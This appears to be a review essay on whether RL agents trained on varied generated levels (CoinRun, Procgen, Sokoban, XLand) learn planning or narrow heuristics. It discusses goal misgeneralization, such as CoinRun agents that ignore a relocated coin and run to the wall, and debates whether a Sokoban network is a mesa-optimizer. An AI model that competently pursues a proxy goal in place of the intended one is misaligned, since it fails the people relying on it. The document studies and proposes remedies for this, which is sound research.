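Interpretability research, which examines the internal workings of networks, has found some collections of this kind. In 2024, researchers reported that a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello computes the state of the board using many separate rules, each covering a small area. They called this a "bag of heuristics", and another group used the same phrase for the way language models do arithmetic. Earlier work on Othello, which Richens and Everitt discuss, had found that such a network has an internal representation of the whole board.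 When researchers edited this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the new position, even for positions outside its training data. The two findings are compatible because many local rules can together maintain an accurate representation of the board.

In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo denies that there is a sharp line between memorised patterns and general intelligence. He argues that to store more and more patterns, a system has to represent them abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, he argues, the system gradually develops a world model. The argument seems right about world models but less convincing about planning, because a system can infer the hidden parts of a pattern without comparing possible actions.

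The rival accounts predict different effects from giving an agent extra steps to compute before it acts. An agent that searches should solve more hard problems, while one that applies fixed rules should gain little. Researchers have tested this with networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.

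## CoinRun and Procgen: many levels, and the cue that never changed

Theorists disagree about whether varied tasks should produce planners or collections of narrow rules. CoinRun, a simple video game with generated levels, provides some evidence. Agents trained on thousands of its levels can play new ones almost perfectly. But the coin they have to collect is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, and when researchers moved it, the agents usually ran to the end without collecting it.

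### What the generators vary

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode, and only the coin brings a reward. For each level, the generator chooses one of three difficulty settings, then the number of sections, the length and height of each section, and how often obstacles appear. The controls, the physics, the kinds of obstacle and the coin's position at the far right stay the same across levels.

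In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) added 15 games to CoinRun to make the Procgen collection. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes that range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. In Heist, a thief collects coloured keys to open the locks that protect a gem. In BossFight, a small spaceship fights a large one whose health and attack pattern differ from level to level. Across the 16 games, the generators determine the artwork, the layout, and where and when objects appear. Researchers normally train a separate agent for each game, so the agent doesn't have to cope with a change of rules.

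The designers deliberately kept the need for memory low. Networks with memory score about the same as networks without it, and good play depends mainly on recognising the important objects and making the right movements. Most of the variation is therefore between lifetimes and visible on the screen, so an agent could in principle handle it with one fixed set of rules.

### How many levels agents need

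In the first CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and his co-authors trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about 2 million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so an agent with few levels played each of them many times. They then tested the agents on unseen levels with no further training. They repeated the experiment with simple mazes, giving the agent a memory because it could see only the cells around it.

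| Training levels | CoinRun: training levels solved | CoinRun: new levels solved | Mazes: training levels solved | Mazes: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

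The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's scores on training levels and on new ones. In CoinRun it shrinks from 33 percentage points with 100 training levels to almost nothing with 16,000, while the mazes need at least four times as many levels. Even the 66.6% score is less impressive than it looks, because a network trained with its view blanked out still collects the coin in about half the levels of the later Procgen version.

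The gap shrank at different rates across Procgen's 16 games, and closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. (The roughly equal threshold in the regression experiments is probably a coincidence, since game levels and regression rules aren't comparable units.) Researchers usually train on far fewer levels so that the gap stays visible. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard protocol as 500 levels per game in the hard version and 200 in the easy one, and reports significant gaps in all 16 games with the usual algorithms.

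Larger networks did better on new levels in both studies. This counts against the idea that a network generalises because it is too small to memorise, at least for networks of this size.

Variety also helped agents in a way that has little to do with memorisation. In a harder version of CoinRun, the average score on training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which skills from easy levels help with hard ones. When they trained agents on a single hard level in each of eight Procgen games, the agents earned no reward in 200 million steps, because random moves almost never reached the goal. Some of the benefit of a varied environment may therefore come from the easy cases it includes.

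Another experiment shows how misleading a training score can be. The agents always played the same sequence of levels, moving to the next whenever they finished one. In most games they mastered the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### What the networks learned to see

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun network that failed only about 1 level in 200. In one of its middle layers they found features, or patterns of activity, that responded to particular objects such as coins, saws, enemies and the ends of platforms. To check that the network used these features, they edited its weights to blind it to saws. Collisions with saws rose from 0.4% of levels to 12.8%, while other failures hardly changed. When the researchers instead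 made the saws invisible, the original network hit them in 32% of levels, so the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting them.

In one of its rare failures, the agent was in mid-air when a passing enemy briefly hid a saw from view, and it drifted too far to the right and hit the saw. The network chose every move from a single frame and had no memory, so it could not plan around an object that had just been hidden.

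The features led Hilton and colleagues to a diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. CoinRun's generator rearranges objects, and the interpretable features were about objects. It uses a small set of images, and the layers that process fine visual detail seemed mostly to have memorised particular arrangements of colour. The rules of the game never change, and the higher layers contained mixtures that the researchers found hard to interpret.

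To test the hypothesis, they chose seven different numbers of levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then judged what share of each network's features made sense, without being told how many levels it had been trained on.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
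| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

(The figures are averages over both networks and, for the features, both judges.)

A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time was left in each one, using irrelevant background objects as landmarks. The overall trend is large, but the measurement is rough. For one of the 100-level networks, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could also guess the number of levels from the shape of some graphs, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

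They also made the artwork more varied, hoping that a standard method for visualising features would then work, but this made no noticeable difference. They suspect that the agent could still solve the game with simple visual shortcuts. If so, variety affects what the agent learns only if it changes what the agent needs to do.

### How much planning contributed

The CoinRun networks choose moves without searching through possible futures. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that does search. MuZero learns a model that predicts rewards, the value of positions and good moves, then explores that model with Monte Carlo tree search, which Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey also used.

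Anand and colleagues compared MuZero with two agents as similar to it as possible, and trained all three on 500 levels of each game. On the Procgen scale, 0 is the score of a network with its view blanked out and 1 is roughly the best achievable score.

| Agent | Learns a model | Uses the model to plan | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly | No | No | 0.36 |
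| Q-learning with a model | Yes | No | 0.45 |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |

Learning a model accounts for 0.09 of the total gain of 0.14, and using it accounts for the other 0.05. Learning to predict what happens next probably gave the network a better internal description of the game, which helped even though the agent never used the predictions. MuZero also trains on the results of its searches, so the 0.05 isn't all due to searching when the agent chooses an action.

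Improving the model helped more than using it for search. When Anand and colleagues added extra prediction tasks to MuZero's training, such as reconstructing the screen, its score rose to between 0.57 and 0.64. Adding screen reconstruction also raised the score of the Q-learning agent with a model to 0.54, only 0.03 below MuZero with the same addition.

These averages combine very different results from individual games. In Miner, where careless digging can bring down a boulder, using the model raised the score from 0.15 to 0.59. In Chaser, which resembles Pac-Man, it lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.24. Anand and colleagues attribute such losses to inaccurate models, whose errors build up as a search extends further ahead. Adding one of the extra prediction tasks raised MuZero's score in Chaser to 0.89, which supports their explanation.

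MuZero scored −0.25 on new mazes, even though Maze seems ideal for a planner. The cheese is worth 10 points and a score of 0 corresponds to 4 points, so MuZero found the cheese in about a quarter of new mazes, compared with about 40% for a network that can't see. A blind agent wanders, which is often all it takes to find the cheese in a small maze, whereas an agent that has learned a bad habit may get stuck. MuZero solved about three-quarters of its training mazes. Five hundred mazes may have been too few to train on, since the earlier maze agents needed more.

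The variety of training levels made far more difference than search. MuZero's average score on new levels was 0.07 after training on 10 levels, 0.50 after 500 and 0.68 with an unlimited supply, though the 0.07 comes from a single run and the 0.68 from only two. Its training score stayed close to 0.72 throughout. MuZero also generalized better to new layouts than to new tasks. After training on 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, it succeeded in 77% of attempts at those tasks but only 18% of attempts at new ones.

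MuZero's designers built search into it, so these results can't show whether training on varied levels would lead an ordinary network to develop its own search.

### The coin experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, ten times as many as Procgen agents need to close the generalisation gap. In every training level, the coin was in its usual place beside the end wall. When the researchers placed it at random in new levels, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped chasms, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

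The reward function was correct, and the agents had trained on an enormous number of levels, but on every level, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

An agent heading right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repetition of the experiment, the agent got 59.1% of the randomly placed coins, compared with a baseline of 55.5% for an agent that ignored the coin. The small difference may just reflect better dodging.

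Langosco and his co-authors also investigated what the agent was aiming for instead. The agent's network has two outputs, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 tests where it reached the wall. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

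Hilton and colleagues' network had a feature for coins, so a network can detect coins whether or not it pursues them. (They used a different version of CoinRun, and didn't test their network with the coin elsewhere.)

Three more experiments produced similar failures:

- **Cheese in the corner:** Agents trained in mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
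- **Line or gem:** Agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The training levels gave no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training algorithm.
- **Keys and chests:** Agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the proportions were reversed, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally one even tried to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which were a display of those it already had.

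### A goal or a rule

All this is goal misgeneralization, because the agents remained competent but behaved as though they had the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated mesa-optimization, which would require the network to search for actions that serve an internal objective.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines a goal by behaviour, so an agent counts as goal-directed if the pursuit of some reward explains its path better than a fixed rule does. In a test on scripted paths in a small grid, this definition gave a path to the goal's old location a probability of more than 99.9% of being goal-directed. But the fixed rules in that comparison could respond only to the cell directly in front, so none of them could express "head for the corner". A broader set of rules would have made the result less clear. "Move right and jump over whatever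 is in the way" describes the CoinRun agent quite well, and a network without memory could follow it. Such a heuristic is the simplest explanation of the coin result, although the result doesn't rule out something more elaborate.

Langosco and colleagues also argue that goal misgeneralization requires a varied training environment. An agent that has memorised a few levels fails on new ones. The variety of platforms and obstacles in CoinRun made the agents skilful enough to handle new levels, even though they ran past the coin.

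### Cues that were reliable in the past

Animals also rely on constant features of their surroundings. *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games* (2023) credits the psychologist James Gibson with the idea that an animal's niche lets it simplify important tasks, as people do when they steer by how the scene flows past them. These shortcuts work as long as the features they depend on stay the same.

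Newly hatched sea turtles find the water by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach, the brightest part is over the sea, but near a lit road it may be inland. A hatchling that crawls towards the road has eyes and flippers that work normally. Its ancestors hatched on beaches that differed in slope, sand and debris, but the sea was nearly always the brighter side.

The CoinRun agents could adapt to new arrangements of platforms, saws and enemies, which had varied during training, but not to a new position for the coin, which had always been in the same place. If evolution works the same way, a lineage that lived through the wet and dry periods in Potts's account might become versatile about food and water without becoming versatile in general. Variability selection would then be a weaker explanation of general intelligence, unless the changes affected nearly everything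 that mattered to the animals.

The reasons for the fixed response may differ, however. In the bandit game, agents kept to the safe arm because exploring the other arm lost them reward. The CoinRun agent could see the coin as it approached, and following it would have earned as much as running right, so the agent learned whichever behaviour was easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect this to favour goals that depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the intended one.

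### Moving the coin

The most direct remedy is to vary the cue. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also collect them in the rest of the level.

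The amount of variation needed depends on the game, and the maze agents needed more than the CoinRun agents. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Perhaps this is because a mouse that heads for the corner usually comes across cheese nearby, whereas a character that runs to the end wall can easily jump over a coin.

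In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a little variation may not be enough to teach the intended goal. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes and the maximum return is 1, an agent that ignores the cheese and heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may stop at this agent. After release, the same agent could fail in nearly every maze.

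They propose training the agent to minimise its worst expected regret, where regret is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the agent gets:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is a level, V is the expected return, and Λ is the distribution of levels, which an adversary picks to make the agent do badly. If the agent always heads for the corner, the adversary can fill the distribution with mazes that have the cheese elsewhere, even if such mazes were originally rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible on this measure comes within ε of the best return under any mixture of the available levels.

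They tested the idea in three small grid games. With ordinary random levels, agents learned the true goal only when it conflicted with the false one in about 10% of levels in two of the games and 1% in the third. They compared this with methods that estimate regret and replay the levels where it is highest. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all of these methods succeeded when the goals conflicted in 1% of levels. The best one, which also edited levels and was given the highest achievable return, succeeded in all three games when the goals conflicted in only 1 level in 100,000.

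Real systems must estimate the highest achievable return, and the researchers used the best score so far on each level. This worked badly in their version of keys and chests, where the level-editing variant did worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high score by chance, so its estimated regret is small and the method neglects the levels the agent most needs.

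The proof also assumes that the revealing levels are available for training and that the reward is correct in them. When the generator never produced such levels, the methods failed unless the editor could create them, for example by moving the cheese. A designer who has not thought of moving the cheese may leave it out of both the generator and the editor. When no revealing level is available before release, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues (2024), who studied agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking.

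## Sokoban agents that learned to plan

CoinRun agents could get through new levels with simple rules such as "move right and jump over obstacles". Sokoban, another game with generated levels, is much harder to play that way, and researchers have found plans inside a network that learned it. The player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and unless that corner is a target the level is lost. As with the simulated prey in patchy terrain, an early commitment to the wrong route can be fatal. (On boards of unlimited size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.)

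Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, generated 900,000 levels for training and held out others for testing. The generator varies the inner walls and the starting positions of the player, boxes and targets. The rules, the number of boxes and the 10-by-10 board size stay the same. The player sees the whole board and the game involves no chance, so the player has nothing to discover during an episode. The game can therefore test for planning but not for learning within a lifetime.

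The team also built two harder sets. The medium set contains levels that a trained network failed to solve in ten attempts. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a stronger network, trained on easy and medium levels, also failed to solve in ten attempts.

### A network without built-in search

Guez and colleagues designed a network called DRC, whose memory is laid out like the board. Each square has its own small set of numbers, and the same weights update every square from its immediate neighbours. The main version has three such layers, and each runs three times before every move. The network has no separate model of the game and no search procedure, and it is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

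It nevertheless beat several networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm:

| Network | Built to imitate planning | Unseen ordinary levels solved after a billion training steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | No | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep image-processing network without memory | No | 96% |
| Simpler image-processing network | No | 92% |
| I2A, which simulates futures with a learned model | Yes | 84% |
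| Network with memory but no grid layout | No | 74% |
| ATreeC, which has a tree of possible moves | Yes | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Yes | 56% |

A nine-layer version of DRC, trained on medium levels, solved about 95% of unseen medium levels and 80% of the hard ones. A conventional tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% of the hard levels, but it took 10 hours, compared with less than 48 minutes for the network alone.

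DRC also handled more boxes than it had trained on. Its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes instead of four, compared with 18.5% for a small version with one layer and one pass per move.

### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested whether trained networks do better with extra computation, as they should if they search, by making them wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Waiting improved DRC's results by about 5% on 5,000 medium levels. The network with memory but no grid layout didn't improve.

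The extra time seems to prevent hasty pushes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of DRC and found a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, with a slight decline beyond 16. Levels that needed more waiting generally had longer solutions. The network solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the network put its first box on a target about four steps too early, earning a small reward for that box but losing the much larger reward for finishing the level.

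This is good evidence that the network computes something useful over several steps, but it doesn't show that the network compares plans. A recurrent network might just need a few passes to work out which box is easiest to move. Researchers had to examine the network's internal computations to find out whether it was comparing plans.

### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

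For the first condition, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. Because a probe can sometimes compute the answer itself, they also trained matching probes on the raw picture of the board. These did far worse, which suggests that the network had already computed the routes.

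The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They also changed in ways that looked like evaluation. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and left the player unable to get behind the box. Over the next few passes, the network replaced this route with a longer one that worked. When the team made the agent wait for five steps on 1,000 levels, the decoded plans predicted its later actions with steadily increasing accuracy.

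The third condition required an intervention. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these levels gave 200 of each kind. They then edited the network's activity to mark squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route with the correct direction. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

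Depending on the layer, the edits succeeded 90% to 99% of the time for walking and 56% to 81% for pushing. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded 28% to 34% of the time for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing, but success varied greatly from one random direction to another. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, editing a few squares also redirected the rest of the decoded plan.

These levels were easy and made for the experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise edit at about 24,000 points in the hard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box redirected it 49% of the time. The network often didn't follow edits toward pushes that would have ruined the level, so the team also counted how often at least one of the three other directions worked, which was 82.5% of the time. Editing the player's planned steps worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the second measure.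 The difference from Bush and colleagues' walking result is probably due to the levels, since in a difficult puzzle most of the player's steps follow from where the boxes have to go.

The box plan also covers moves far in advance. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

### Pacing to gain time

Sometimes the agent walks in a circle without touching a box and ends up where it started. Each step loses 0.1 points, so this looks like a plain mistake. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent is usually buying time to finish its plan, and several results support them:

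- Most of the 13,702 cycles they recorded on medium levels began within the first five steps, when a bad push does the most damage.
- On hard levels, the decoded plan was worse when a cycle began than at comparable moments without one (an accuracy score of 51 against 68 out of 100), and it improved about 60% faster during the cycle.
- Six steps of forced waiting removed about 75% of the early cycles.
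- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

They also retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents used this action in place of walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent in cycles stayed about the same.

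Unlike most artificial agents, this one gave up reward to compute for longer. It may not have any concept of stalling, though. A probe for detecting whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31 out of 100, compared with 13 for always answering yes. The agent may simply pace when no planned push is strong enough to trigger a move.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the procedure to individual weights. The network has 96 channels, each a map with one number per square. They identified 59 as path channels, which store future movements. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will go right. When the team erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing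 a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't mainly due to there being more path channels.

The network builds a route in four stages:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets switch on a few path squares beside them.
2. Other weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, copy the activity to the next square in the same direction. They work forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the two ends meet. Weaker connections allow turns, so a route normally goes straight until something blocks it.
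3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase the part that led to the dead end.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

One test level illustrates the third stage. Starting from a target, the network extended a route upwards to a wall, turned right and hit another wall. The negative values then travelled back to the earlier junction, where the network switched to a different turn that led to a complete route. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a path straight through it. In situations drawn from 512 levels, the same kind of intervention stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 49% in the channels for imminent ones.

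For the fourth stage, they built a level with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared at first, but one suppressed the other within two steps. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active.

The suppression developed early, after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four more networks with different random starting weights developed the same kinds of channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression pattern.

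### Whether this is search

The researchers disagree about what to call the procedure. Bush and colleagues compare it to bidirectional search, a standard method that works from the start and the goal at once, and they think the network evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that it does not search, because they found no sign that it holds several plans at once or assigns a value to each. The amount of waiting a level needed was also only weakly related to how much work A*, a conventional search algorithm, had to do on it.

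The 2025 analysis removes the first of those objections, since the network clearly can hold competing routes and discard one. But its way of choosing between them is crude. It normally prefers short routes because they join up sooner, and it apparently never compares their lengths. When Taufeeque and colleagues filled in all but two squares of a 13-square route and a 7-square route, the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares unfilled on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one.

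This still counts as planning by the definition used so far, because the network detects that a route runs into a wall before any box moves, and it picks between alternatives. But it predicts little beyond whether a route connects, and it makes odd mistakes. On one level, it tries forever to put two boxes on the same target. On others, moving the player by one square changes the chosen plan for no good reason.

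Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer. They point out that its internal objective differs slightly from its reward, because the reward penalises every step while the activity in the path channels does not depend on a route's length. The label is defensible, but "objective" may be too strong. Routes start at targets because the weights respond to targets, and nobody has found a separate representation of the goal that could be swapped for another. The network can put together new sequences of moves, but only for pushing boxes around a grid.

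Within Sokoban, the routine transfers fairly well. Bush and colleagues' agent formed sensible plans when walls appeared or vanished during a level, and even on boards with no player. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of their network that accepts only 10-by-10 boards, then tested it on collected puzzles. The network solved 45% of those that fit the original size, but only 13% of those that were both taller and wider. It could follow simple zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on every larger board, however long it waited.

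According to the 2025 analysis, this happens because the activity that marks a route fades as the route gets longer, and training on small boards never required it to last. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. The network's competence depended on board size, which had been constant in training, like the position of the coin in CoinRun.

There is little evidence from other games. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of plans in a DRC agent that learned a simplified Pac-Man, but that agent was trained separately from the Sokoban one. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

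### Levels, architecture and irreversible moves

The extension kernels fit the compression argument well, since one small set of weights finds routes through hundreds of thousands of levels. But DRC's design already applies the same weights to every square, so the agent didn't have to learn to reuse them.

Guez and colleagues trained their networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000 levels, the main network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for the small version. Fewer levels hurt generalisation, but the architecture also made a large difference when the levels were the same. Boxworld, a game of keys and locked boxes, gave similar results.

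Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. Guez and colleagues attribute this to the lack of easy levels that lead to harder ones, the same explanation Cobbe and colleagues gave for CoinRun.

These experiments measured how many levels the networks solved, and none of the four studies looked for plans in networks trained on fewer levels. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. used the full training set. We therefore don't know whether variety caused the planning. A network trained on a single level could memorise the solution, so some variety is presumably necessary, but that could mean a handful of levels or many thousands. An obvious next step would be to probe the networks trained on 1,000 and 10,000 levels, although a weak plan in the network trained on fewer levels might only mean that it had learned the game badly.

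Training on the same varied levels didn't give every network the same abilities. The network without a grid layout solved far fewer levels and gained nothing from extra time. A network can have a plan without recurrence, however. Taufeeque and colleagues could read box routes from a ResNet, which has no memory between moves, almost as accurately as from DRC. The ResNet computes its plan afresh at each move, so it can't improve the plan by waiting, and it solves fewer of the harder levels.

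The irreversible moves probably matter too. A hasty push can make a level unsolvable, and waiting and pacing help largely by preventing such pushes. But every Sokoban agent in these studies faced the same rule against pulling boxes, so the experiments can't separate the rule's effect from that of the varied levels. Letting the player pull boxes too would keep the variety and remove most of the dead ends. If agents trained on that version still formed long plans, irreversibility would not be essential.

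## XLand: agents trained on a vast space of games

CoinRun and Sokoban have a new layout on every level, but the goal is always the same. In XLand, DeepMind's simulated 3D world, a program generates the goals too. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) report in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that agents trained in XLand could score in games they had never encountered, including capture the flag and hide and seek. The agents seem to have done this with a few widely useful habits, and the design of the network and its training directly encouraged several of them.

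### A world, a goal and other players

Each XLand task combines a world, a goal for every player, and the co-players who share the world with the agent.

To build a world, the generator lays out tiles of different heights on a grid, with ramps between levels, and scatters cubes, pyramids, spheres and slabs in three colours. Each player has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds, and the tagging gadget removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position. A 9-by-9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ usable layouts.

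The goals are logical formulas. Their building blocks are about 200 simple statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "I am near the yellow sphere" or "the opponent is not holding the purple cube". The generator joins statements with "and" to form an option, and joins options with "or" to form a goal. Three options of three statements each allow more than 10¹⁸ different goals. A player earns one point on every step at which its formula is true:

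$$r_g(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s)$$

φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if statement j of option i is true in state s, and 0 otherwise. The minimum requires every statement in an option to be true, and the maximum requires only one option to meet that condition.

An agent can meet one of the paper's example goals either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere or by being near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it.

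| Situation | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent holds the purple sphere, but the yellow one is across the room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent holds the purple sphere beside the yellow one, with no opponent in view | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere and sees an empty-handed opponent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but the opponent picks up the yellow sphere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

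An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of simulated time, so an agent that meets its goal at step 300 and continues to meet it collects about 600 points. The agent sees the world in first person and receives its own goal. It doesn't see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to work out from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

XLand's controls, physics, gadgets and kinds of object never change. The agent always receives its goal, so it has no rules to discover, though a later system, AdA, trained on a version of XLand with hidden rules. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that the agents played roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, so their goals varied far more than their landscapes.

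### Five generations of training

An agent learns little from a task that it always fails or has already mastered, and a space this large contains many of both. Stooke and colleagues therefore used dynamic task generation, which picks tasks to suit each agent's current ability. The agent plays a candidate task ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task goes into training only if it passes three filters:

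1. The agent seldom scores highly. For example, the filter might reject any task on which the agent exceeds 450 points in even one of its ten attempts.
2. The agent nearly always beats the random policy, perhaps by at least 2 points in all ten attempts. This removes tasks that are still too hard.
3. The random policy scores poorly, perhaps below 5 points on average. This removes tasks on which luck is enough.

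The best thresholds change as an agent improves, so the team adjusted them by population-based training. Many agents train in parallel, each with its own thresholds. From time to time, the system compares two agents on a separate set of tasks. If one is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, a copy of it with slightly altered thresholds replaces the other. This adds a form of natural selection in an outer loop around gradient descent.

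The first two generations trained with a reward called self reward-play. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that already meets its goal risks losing points by touching anything. It can't see its reward, so it may learn to avoid moving objects at all. Self reward-play rewards the agent each time its goal changes from false to true or back again. To keep earning reward, the agent has to move things around to meet the goal, undo it and meet it again.

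The last three generations used the ordinary reward. The networks in each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and that agent also joined the pool of co-players. In the last generation, each agent took 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, averaging about 65 episodes per task.

### Scores on unfamiliar tasks

The main test had 1,678 pairings of a world with a game, each played with seven different co-players, making 11,746 tasks. The team kept these worlds and games out of training. Raw scores are hard to compare between games, so the team divided each score by an estimate of the best achievable score, based on the strongest mixture of agents they had already trained.

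| Measure on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent earned any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

A median of 112% means the final agent beat the reference agents in more than half of the games, but it doesn't show that the agent played better than people or nearly perfectly.

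The agent scored no points in 5% of the tasks, all of which Stooke and colleagues judged impossible for a human as well. Nearly all of these required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics bug had put the target out of reach. The agent therefore scored in every test task that a person could solve, but this is a low standard, since a single point out of a possible 900 counts as success.

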